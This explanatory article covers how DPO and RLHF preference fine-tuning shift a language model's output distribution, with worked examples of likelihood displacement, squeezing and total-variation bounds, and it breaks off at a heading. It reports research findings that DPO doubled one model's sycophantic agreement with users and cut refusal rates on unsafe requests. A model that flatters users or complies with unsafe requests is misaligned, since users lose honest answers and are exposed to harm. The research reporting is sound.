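# How preference fine-tuning shifts a language model's output distribution, and what this does to writing quality and benchmark scores

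## What preference fine-tuning changes in a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing (pretraining) and then, usually, on examples of good answers to prompts (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Preference fine-tuning comes next. It trains the model on pairs of responses, making the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

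A language model generates every response from the same weights, so an update based on a few comparisons also changes the probabilities of text that nobody compared. Whether this does any harm depends on how much the probabilities change, which tokens they change for, and the method later used to sample text.

### How a model turns scores into text

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the network computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p that sum to 1:

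p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a model's vocabulary held only four tokens, and after the opening "The sky turned" it gave "dark" a logit of 3, "grey" 2, "red" 1 and "seven" −2. The exponentials of these logits are 20.1, 7.39, 2.72 and 0.14, which add up to 30.3. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 66.2%, 24.4%, 9.0% and 0.4%.

Adding 5 to all four logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential in the numerator and denominator by e⁵, which cancels. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a drop of 2 in one logit during training can't be interpreted without knowing how the others changed. Because all the tokens share a denominator, changing one logit also changes the other tokens' probabilities. If only the logit for "dark" falls, from 3 to 1, its probability falls to 21.0% and each of the other three probabilities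 grows 2.34-fold.

A language model's output distribution consists of the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens and to whole responses. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it.

A program still has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. Plain sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Temperature sampling divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. At T = 0.5, "dark" rises to 86.7% and "seven" falls to nearly zero, while at T = 2, "dark" drops to 48.6% and "seven" rises to 4.0%. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

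Even at T = 1, unlikely tokens cause problems in long texts. A nonsense token with a 0.4% chance at every position would appear about four times in a thousand-token story. Truncated sampling discards such tokens before the draw and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. In the example, top-p at 0.9 keeps "dark" and "grey" (90.6% together), while min-p at 0.1 sets the threshold at 6.6% and also keeps "red".

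Min-p sampling discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, so even a drastic change in a probability can leave the sampled text unchanged. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which that fraction is 10%. "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", has 0.0005. The paper's method cuts "Tapestry" a hundredfold, to 0.0099, but "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely, so the sampler discards it and writes "Tapestry" anyway.

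Training can sample from a model's full output distribution even when users only see text sampled from a truncated one. For example, the reinforcement-learning runs in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) sampled with temperature 1 and top-p 1, settings that exclude no tokens.

### The objective and its optimum

Preference fine-tuning uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen continuation and a rejected one. People or other models can choose between the continuations. Training also needs a reference model for comparison, which is a frozen copy of the model from before preference fine-tuning.

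Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective that RLHF already used. Write x for the prompt, y for a response, π for the model in training, π_ref for the reference model and r(x,y) for the reward, a number for how good the response is. Training should then maximise

average of r(x,y) over responses sampled from π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and β sets its price. Without it the model could drift into text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-reward answers. The KL divergence in the penalty is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, taken over responses sampled from the trained model:

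KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

It is zero only when the two distributions coincide. A second measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(π, π_ref) = ½ · Σ_y | π(y|x) − π_ref(y|x) |

Total variation (TV) ranges from 0 to 1. If we draw one sample from each model and coordinate the draws so that they match as often as possible, TV is the probability that they differ. Both measures work equally well for the next token at a single position.

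The objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert writes out the short proof line by line in *Lecture 6* of his online course on RLHF. Since r equals β·log exp(r/β), the quantity to average, r − β·log(π/π_ref), is the same as −β·log( π / (π_ref·exp(r/β)) ). Dividing the inner denominator by Z(x) turns it into a probability distribution, π_opt, and adds a term that does not depend on π. The objective is then β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_opt). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the distributions match, so the best π is π_opt.

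Suppose that a prompt has just three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1 the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. The products are 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739, their sum Z is 2.154, and division gives 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343. Smaller values of β go the same way, only further:

| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL | TV |
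|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.268 | 0.660 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 0.56 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 0.90 |

At β = 0.5, response B becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, even though its reward is twice that model's average. A response becomes more likely only if its multiplier exceeds Z(x), the average multiplier under the reference model. At low β, the best response raises that average above the multipliers of merely good responses.

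Response A never quite disappears. Huang, in *Characterizing Output Distribution Shift under Preference Tuning under the Bradley-Terry Model*, an informal note, states the general rule: if rewards are finite, every response that the reference model could produce keeps some probability at the optimum. (A truncated sampler may still never produce it.)

The solution is also a softmax, with log π_ref + r/β in place of the logits, so the same cancellation applies. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the optimal policy nor the predicted preferences.

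### From the optimum to the DPO loss

In classic RLHF, developers fit a separate reward model to the preference pairs and then run reinforcement learning against it. They cannot simply compute π_opt, because Z(x) runs over every possible response. DPO gets around this by reading the formula backwards, so that the reward becomes a function of the model:

r(x,y) = β · log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

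The other ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model of choice. It puts the probability that a rater prefers response y_w to response y_l at σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Substitute the rewritten reward, and the awkward term β·log Z(x) drops out, since both responses answer the same prompt. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can evaluate. Put the model in training where π_opt stood, minimise the negative log-probability of the recorded choices, and the result is the DPO loss for a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

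loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference, so the bracketed term is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by increasing this term. Because the loss depends only on the difference inside the brackets, the chosen response can become less likely even as the loss falls. This is one of several side effects of the DPO gradient.

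*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint in DPO as implicit, entering through π_ref. The loss has no term that measures KL divergence. Lambert contrasts this with online reinforcement learning, which samples new responses during training and applies a KL penalty to each. In DPO, the dataset and β determine the optimum before training begins, and no term corrects for drift away from it.

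### What makes an update aggressive

An aggressive update allows or causes the model to move far from the reference model. A low β, a high learning rate, many training steps, and a high target for preference accuracy all make an update more aggressive. Preference accuracy is the share of training pairs in which the model scores the chosen continuation above the rejected one.

A smaller β requires a larger change in the model's probabilities to reach the same σ. For σ to reach 0.9 on a pair, the bracket in the loss must reach log 9 divided by β. With β = 1 that is 2.2, a ninefold change in the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one. With β = 0.1 it is 22, a change in the odds of about 3.5 billion-fold. Spread over a response of several hundred tokens, 22 is a small change per token, but it is enormous for a single token. Paech and colleagues trained on single tokens when they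 used DPO at β = 0.1 to rid models of overused phrases.

Learning rate and number of steps determine how far training moves the model, and they matter more than the formula for π_opt suggests. The formula assumes finite rewards, which implies that raters sometimes disagree. A real dataset typically records one judgment per pair, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the bracketed term grows, so something other than the loss has to stop the run. One way is to stop at a chosen preference accuracy. Paech and colleagues used 85% in their main runs. In a separate experiment they trained Google's gemma-3-12b to successively higher targets, and with DPO the writing quality fell sharply beyond about 40%. Their rejected tokens were ones the model tended to pick, so training had to reverse its ranking. Raising β to 1.0 lessened the damage but also reduced suppression of the unwanted phrases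 by 15.9%.

Published settings vary considerably. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ by default, but β = 0.5 for summarisation. *GAW-PO* (2026) used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, in one pass over about 209,000 pairs. *WildTrace* (2026) used β = 5 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, one-eightieth of its rate for supervised fine-tuning. Its β may not be directly comparable with the others, because some versions of DPO average the log-probabilities over the length of the response instead of summing them, and these need a much larger β to keep the model equally close to the reference model.

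### Where the stage sits in 2025 and 2026

In openly documented pipelines, preference fine-tuning is typically the middle stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, describes supervised fine-tuning, then preference fine-tuning with DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. It reports gains at each stage for its reasoning model. The 7B version of that model was trained on about 200,000 preference pairs, compared with 2.3 million supervised examples, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). Even so, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed elevated through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) outlines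 a pipeline with no DPO stage, in which specialist models go through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and are then distilled into one model. For tasks without a checkable answer, a model that grades against written rubrics replaces the usual reward model. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, considers DPO a path to a solid model but not to the best one.

### Which shift, and which outcomes

In machine learning, "distribution shift" usually means that a model is given inputs unlike those it was trained on. Rafailov and colleagues use the phrase this way when they take models trained to summarise Reddit posts and test them on news articles. From here on it refers to outputs, as it does in Huang's title, and means the difference between a model's output distribution before and after fine-tuning, which can occur even when the prompts stay the same.

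A shift in a model's output distribution can affect both the quality of freely sampled text and scores on fixed tests, but the two do not necessarily change together. Paech and colleagues measured both. They had models write stories of around 30,000 tokens over many turns, and another language model graded the stories against a rubric. The fixed tests were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has grade-school math problems.

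Preference training could reduce benchmark performance even before DPO. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that this happened in the RLHF pipeline of Ouyang and colleagues (2022). Mixing pretraining updates back in recovered some of the lost performance without lowering people's ratings of the model's answers.

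## How strong preference updates change more than they target

The DPO loss for a preference pair depends on the probabilities of two responses, but minimising it also changes the probabilities of many others. The reasons are easiest to see in a pair with the same prompt and the same preceding text, where only one token differs. Paech and colleagues trained on such pairs.

### Two tokens at one position

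Call the chosen token w and the rejected token l. A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

log p_w = z_w − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, and it is the only place where other tokens could enter the loss. Two tokens at the same position have the same denominator, so it cancels in the difference:

log p_w − log p_l = z_w − z_l

Let g be the gap gained over the reference model, meaning the current value of z_w − z_l minus its value in the reference model. The DPO loss is then −log σ(βg). Since the derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), the chain rule gives

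∂loss/∂z_w = −β·σ(−βg)

∂loss/∂z_l = +β·σ(−βg)

∂loss/∂z_k = 0 for every other token k

If training could edit logits directly, a step of gradient descent would raise the chosen logit, lower the rejected one by the same amount and leave the rest unchanged.

The other probabilities would still change, because the softmax denominator changes. In the earlier example, "The sky turned", if "dark" is the rejected token and "red" is the chosen one, the update might lower the logit of "dark" by 1 and raise the logit of "red" by 1. "Dark" then falls from 66.2% to 33.1%, and "red" rises from 9.0% to 33.1%. "Grey" also rises, from 24.4% to 33.1%, although its logit hasn't changed.

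Spillover of this sort is mild. The probabilities of all tokens outside the pair scale by the same factor, so their relative odds don't change. The chosen token also doesn't become less likely, because a small step s changes its log-probability by s·(1 − p_w + p_l), which is never negative.

But training changes weights, and the logits share nearly all of them. In its last layer the network computes z_k as the inner product of two vectors. One is the hidden embedding h, which encodes the text so far, and the other is an "unembedding" vector W_k that belongs to token k. To widen z_w − z_l, training moves h in the direction W_w − W_l. That movement changes every other logit as well, in proportion to ⟨W_k, W_w − W_l⟩, so a token can rise or fall steeply without appearing in any training pair. (Final Token Preference Optimization, or FTPO, the alternative that Paech and colleagues propose, penalises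 movement in these other logits.)

### How long the push lasts

Both non-zero derivatives have the size β·σ(−βg), which starts at β/2, when the gap g is zero, and shrinks as g grows. Rafailov and colleagues explain it as a weight that is larger the more wrongly the model orders a pair, so that training concentrates on pairs the model hasn't yet learned. How large the gap must be before a pair counts as learned depends on β. The last three columns below give the share of the initial size that remains at each gap.

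| Gap g | Odds of chosen against rejected, relative to the reference model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 95% | 76% | 54% |
| 5 | 148 times | 76% | 15% | 1% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 54% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 485 million times | 24% | 0.01% | practically 0 |

At g = 5, the odds of the chosen token against the rejected one are 148 times their original value. By then the push has nearly stopped with β = 1, but with β = 0.1 it is still at about three quarters of its initial strength. The push with β = 0.1 starts out ten times weaker than with β = 1, but by g = 5 it is more than five times stronger (0.038 against 0.007).

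These extra updates change shared weights, so they keep shifting logits outside the pair long after the model has learned the preference. This is consistent with Paech and colleagues' finding that a β of 1.0 did less damage to writing quality.

### When the chosen token loses probability

A direct edit of the logits could never lower the chosen token's probability, so a fall at a single position must come through the shared weights. Such falls can be very large. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave models a statement and had them indicate with one token whether they agreed. After supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of answers. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

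| Model | Training pair | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space; "Yes" in several spellings |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "No"; "yes", "Yeah" |
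| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "Sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall along with the loss, which Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement. The size of the fall is a poor guide to the harm. The largest fall, 0.96 for Llama-3-8B, is benign because the probability moved to "yes" in lower case or with a space in front, which means the same thing. Displacement can be harmful when the two tokens in a pair have similar meanings, such as "No" preferred over "Never", because the probability can move to a token with the opposite meaning.

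A made-up case shows how. Suppose the unembedding vectors have two coordinates, the first running from denial to affirmation and the second from emphatic to plain. Let "No" be (−2, 1), "Never" (−3, 0) and "Yes" (2, 1). Then "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1). Adding that vector to h changes the logit of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +3. If the three tokens started at 85%, 5% and 10%, they end at 13%, 0.1% and 86%. The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by 2, so the DPO loss has fallen, and the model now usually answers "Yes". "Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so a step away from it is also a step towards affirmation. (The unembedding vectors train too. Their own updates raise "No" and lower "Never" directly, so in a real model the two effects compete.)

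Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. At a single position, the tokens that gain most in log-probability are those whose vectors align best with W_w − W_l, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The chosen token's log-probability falls further the more its vector aligns with the rejected token's.

The experiments used one prompt, one-token answers and small models, with eight billion parameters at most, so they differ greatly from an ordinary training run. But their simplicity helps rule out some explanations. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists the causes that earlier work had proposed, including limited model capacity, interference between many training samples and the initial supervised stage. Using a single prompt rules out interference between samples and hardly strains a model's capacity. Razin and colleagues also got similar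 falls from base models that had skipped the supervised stage.

### Full responses

Most preference pairs consist of whole responses. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a pair from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The chosen answer is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected one is "Dan got coke out of the cooler".

Both answers begin with "Dan" after the same prompt, so that token's contributions cancel completely. At the next token, a comma in one answer and "got" in the other, the softmax denominators still cancel. After that, the preceding text differs, so each token has its own softmax denominator and nothing cancels. DPO pushes up every remaining token of the chosen answer and pushes down every remaining token of the rejected one, including "out of the cooler", even though the chosen answer ends with the same words. As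 *GAW-PO* points out, each rejected token contributes equally in standard DPO, whether or not it had anything to do with the rejection.

Whether the chosen response gains or loses depends on how much the two pushes overlap. Let G_w and G_l be the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x) with respect to all the weights, and let s be the learning rate times β·σ(−βg). A small step then changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

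Δ log π(y_w|x) = s·( ‖G_w‖² − ⟨G_w, G_l⟩ )

Δ log π(y_l|x) = s·( ⟨G_w, G_l⟩ − ‖G_l‖² )

The change in the chosen response's log-probability minus the change in the rejected response's is s·‖G_w − G_l‖². This is never negative, so the gap never narrows. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever the overlap ⟨G_w, G_l⟩ exceeds ‖G_w‖², which requires the two responses to be similar and the rejected one to have the larger gradient. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* calls this coupling "gradient entanglement" and notes that it can also make the rejected response more likely along with the chosen one, which is a safety problem if the rejected response is dangerous.

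Razin and colleagues derived a score for spotting such pairs before training. They sum the hidden embeddings over all positions of each response, giving H_w and H_l, and compute

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

CHES stands for "centered hidden embedding similarity". The score replaces the gradients in the condition above with hidden embeddings, and a high score predicts that the chosen response will become less probable. The derivation assumes that training can set each hidden embedding freely, which it can't, so the score needed a test. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and trained on groups of 512 pairs from five points along the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups they gained probability. The number of edits separating the two responses did not predict these changes. High-scoring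 pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one, because the embeddings of different responses nearly always have a positive inner product and a longer response contributes more embeddings.

"Unintentional Unalignment" also reports an attempt to use DPO to make two chat models better at refusing unsafe requests, which made them worse at it. Each training pair consisted of two replies sampled from the model itself, with refusal preferred to compliance. The models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both replies were refusals and DPO had to favour one refusal over another. Although no pair ranked compliance above refusal, refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on held-out prompts. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted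 CHES scores raised refusal rates instead.

Displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary chat training. Razin and colleagues infer this from the many runs in which DPO improved general instruction following. A request such as "suggest a name for my cat" has many good answers, so moving probability from one to another does little harm. A mathematics problem has few correct solutions, so probability that moves away from a correct solution will often go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites four earlier papers that found DPO tending to degrade mathematics and reasoning, and attributes the decline to this shift towards wrong answers.

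### The squeezing effect

After the two responses diverge, the update that lowers the probability of a rejected token l acts on a softmax in which no chosen token is raised to balance it. The derivative of log p_l is 1 − p_l with respect to the logit of l and −p_k with respect to the logit of any other token k. A step of size η against l therefore lowers its logit by η(1 − p_l) and raises the logit of each other token k by η·p_k, so the logits of the other tokens that were already most likely rise the most.

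The table compares two steps of size 2 on four tokens with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. One step is against the least likely token, D, and the other is against the most likely token, A.

| Token | Before | Logit change, step against D | After | Logit change, step against A | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +1.40 | 0.87 | −0.60 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.40 | 0.09 | +0.40 | 0.37 |
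| C | 0.09 | +0.18 | 0.03 | +0.18 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.01 | −1.98 | 0.0004 | +0.02 | 0.013 |

D's probability was only 0.01, so it could fall by no more than that. Yet A gained 0.17, almost all of it from B and C, two tokens that nobody had rejected. The step against A instead spread probability over the alternatives.

When a small step pushes down token l, any other token k also loses probability if p_k is below S − p_l, where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the tokens. S is large when the distribution is peaked. In the example S is 0.538, so a step against D lowers every token with a probability below 0.528, which is every token except A. A step against A makes the threshold negative, so every other token gains probability. A step of 2 at a single position is far larger than one real update, but a training run makes thousands of updates.

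Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They proved that in logistic regression models, lowering the probability of a rejected token always raises the probability of the most likely other token. They also showed that the effect gets worse as the distribution becomes more peaked and the rejected token less likely. Language models typically have peaked distributions after supervised fine-tuning, and rejected responses are often unlikely because many datasets take both the preferred and rejected responses from other models or from people.

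Ren and Sutherland experimented on small, older models, using Pythia with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs and, for 500 of the prompts, tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and various unrelated texts. None of these groups gained probability during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the most likely next token at every position in each chosen response. The combined log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the chosen responses by less, from −130 to −90, even though it trains on them directly. The top tokens reflect what the model already favoured and don't necessarily make a good response. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this shift towards already favoured tokens explains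 why models sometimes start repeating phrases after too much DPO.

If pushing down unlikely text causes the problem, making that text more likely beforehand should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this by running supervised fine-tuning on both the rejected and the chosen responses before DPO, instead of on the chosen ones alone. Other responses then lost probability more slowly during DPO. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model to the ordinary one in 69% of comparisons, and Claude preferred it in 60%. Before DPO, both judges had slightly preferred the ordinary model, as expected, since the other had just been trained on worse answers. This experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than the log-probability curves alone, because it changes the supposed cause and shows that the effect changes too.

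A low β makes squeezing worse. In principle, the weight β·σ(−βg) should weaken the push on responses that are already unlikely, since the gap is usually wide by then. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, finds that this damping is often too weak for "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. This is because at β = 0.1 even a gap of 10 leaves more than half of the push in place, as the β table shows.

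Likelihood displacement describes what happens to the probability of the chosen response, and squeezing is one of several possible causes. Later papers sometimes treat the two as the same thing, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the terms as synonyms. In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, the probability OLMo-1B gave to "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 during training. Squeezing would have raised it, because squeezing always makes the most likely token more likely. The terms that cause squeezing also cancel at a single position, so the fall must have come from the overlap between the tokens' vectors. Squeezing alone doesn't easily explain the refusal experiment either, because the rejected replies came from the model itself and so were seldom very unlikely.

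Preventing displacement doesn't prevent the other side effects. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) examines a variant of DPO with an added supervised term that keeps the chosen response's probability from falling. The chosen response's implicit reward, which is β times the log-ratio of its probability under the trained model to that under the reference model, stayed between −0.072 and +0.052. The rejected response's reward dropped to −14.2, so nearly all of the gap between the two rewards came from making the rejected response less likely. Performance on tasks outside the training target still got worse.

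### What the rejected responses contribute

One remedy is to push less hard against rejected responses, which Yang and colleagues did by multiplying the rejected log-ratio in the DPO loss by a factor f between 0 and 1. The change for the chosen response then becomes s·( ‖G_w‖² − f·⟨G_w, G_l⟩ ), so a smaller f helps the chosen response whenever the overlap ⟨G_w, G_l⟩ is positive. With Llama 3-8B, they found a positive overlap in 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs.

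A weaker push also tends to shrink the reward margin, the difference in implicit reward between chosen and rejected responses. Yang and colleagues' analysis predicts this for 81.7% of the same pairs. In training runs on Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B, chosen responses kept more of their probability and margins shrank, as predicted. Yang and colleagues recommend an f close to 1, which only slightly reduces accuracy in ranking the pairs. Their models also did better than plain DPO on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions that a language model grades, and in direct comparisons of answers, so a larger margin does not guarantee a better model. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) starts from the same observation and weakens the push only for rejected responses that have already become unlikely.

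There is also evidence that the rejected responses help training. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues split the DPO gradient into the part that raises chosen responses and the part that lowers rejected ones. Across the saved checkpoints, they calculated whether each part was moving the model towards or away from the answers that the fully trained model gave to held-out prompts. These results too come from small models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B.

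On prompts like those in training, the chosen responses did most to move the model towards its eventual answers. On helpfulness prompts from a different dataset, the chosen responses did this early in training while the rejected ones hindered it, but later the two swapped roles. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why DPO generalises better to unfamiliar prompts than supervised fine-tuning does.

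The method has a weakness, since a model's final answers could be bad, and moving towards them would then not be an improvement. A second experiment partly addresses this. Wang and colleagues removed the push against rejected responses early in training, when it opposed movement towards the final answers. In a separate run, they removed the push towards chosen responses late in training, when it had become the opposing push. Both changes lowered the model's win rate, so the opposing push seems to be a useful restraint. A version of DPO that shifts weight from the chosen to the rejected responses as training goes on beat standard DPO on the same two models and on Llama3-8B.

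Wang and colleagues also object to using the squeezing effect as a general account of DPO. The proof covers a single update in which a negative gradient acts alone. In a full run, the chosen responses also contribute gradients and the distribution keeps changing, so the result for one update may not hold for the whole run. This limits what can be concluded from the four-token example, but it doesn't undermine Ren and Sutherland's measurements, which came from complete DPO runs that used both chosen and rejected responses. The two results are compatible, because rejected responses can improve answers to new prompts for part of a run and still, with enough epochs and unlikely enough text, concentrate probability on the top tokens.

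The effect of a negative gradient seems to depend a good deal on how likely the rejected text is. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) attributes squeezing to the improper use of negative gradients, which suggests that they can also be used properly. Reinforcement learning may be an example, since the model learns from answers it has just sampled, which tend to be likely. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* reports training models of four to eight billion parameters on mathematics problems using only their wrong answers. The models became more likely to solve a problem within k attempts, for every k up to 256. Models that learned only from correct answers improved on the first attempt but got worse at large k, because their answers had become less varied. The step against token A in the table is similar, since lowering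 the probability of a likely option frees probability for the alternatives.

Training on answers sampled from the model does not fully remove the problem. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. They found that correct answers sometimes gained almost no probability during training, or lost some.

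## Why changes to low-probability tokens usually matter less, and when they matter

An update to shared weights changes the logits of nearly every token in the vocabulary, but in most positions the model nearly always samples from a handful of them. If a token's probability rises tenfold, from one in a million to ten in a million, the model writes it only about nine more times in a million draws. The effect on text depends on how many draws change, which we can calculate from the probabilities before and after the update.

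### Counting the draws that change

Comparing one draw from the reference model with one from the fine-tuned model doesn't show how often fine-tuning changes the token at a position, because two draws can differ by chance. In the "The sky turned" example (66.2% "dark", 24.4% "grey", 9.0% "red" and 0.4% "seven"), two independent draws from the same probabilities differ 49% of the time. *Trees from Marginals* (2026) describes the same problem in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check. If the large model checks a draft by drawing its own token independently, it rejects many drafts even when the two models are identical.

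The solution is a coupling, a rule for drawing from both distributions together so that the results match as often as possible. Let p be the reference model's probabilities and q the fine-tuned model's.

1. Draw a token i from p.
2. Keep it with probability min(1, q_i/p_i).
3. Otherwise, replace it with one of the tokens that gained probability, chosen in proportion to the gain q_j − p_j.

The token from step 1 follows p, and the final token follows q exactly. They match with probability Σ_i min(p_i, q_i), which equals 1 − TV(p, q). No other way of drawing one token from p and one from q makes them match more often, because the probability that both are token i is at most min(p_i, q_i). *Accelerated Diffusion Models via Speculative Sampling* (2025) proves this and notes that speculative decoding already uses this procedure.

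Suppose that fine-tuning cuts the probability of "dark" to 21.0%, as in the earlier calculation, and raises the probabilities of the other three tokens. The coupling keeps every "grey", "red" and "seven" draw and 32% of the "dark" draws. It replaces the rest of the "dark" draws, which make up 45% of all draws, and this share equals the total variation distance.

If a token's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the other tokens share what it lost, the sampled token changes at about one in five such positions. If the probability instead falls from 0.0001 to 0.00005, the sampled token changes at only about one in 20,000. More generally, a small change δ in one token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)·δ, so the same small change affects about 2,400 times as many sampled tokens when p is 0.4 as when it is 0.0001.

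### From one token to a whole text

As long as two coupled texts agree, both models are continuing the same words, so we can repeat the procedure at the next position. The chance that the texts ever differ is then at most the sum of the distances along the way. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, prove this bound:

TV(whole texts) ≤ average of Σ_t TV_t over texts sampled from one of the models

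Here TV_t is the total variation distance between the two next-token distributions at position t, given the preceding text. If TV_t is 0.00005 at every position of a 200-token answer, the sum is 0.01, and the coupled answers differ at most 1% of the time.

The sum of the distances doesn't limit the probability once it is above 1, so long texts need a sharper bound. If the distance at position t is at most ε_t whatever tokens came before, the chance of any difference is at most 1 − Π_t (1 − ε_t). *SimpleMark* (2026) proves this form for text watermarks, which hide a message by altering how the model picks tokens. With a distance of 0.001 at every position, this bound is 18% for 200 tokens and 63% for 1,000, while the sum is 20% and 100%.

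The whole-text distance also limits what any test of sampled text can detect. As Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, explain, a bound on total variation is a bound on the change in any test that tries to tell the distributions apart. If the distance for a prompt is 0.01, the share of answers that pass a grader's check can change by at most one percentage point, whatever the grader looks for. (This doesn't cover benchmarks that score fixed answers the model never sampled.)

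Under both bounds, two texts count as different even if they differ by a single synonym. Neither bound limits how different the texts become, because after the first mismatch the models are continuing from different text, and everything that follows may differ.

### What truncation and greedy decoding hide

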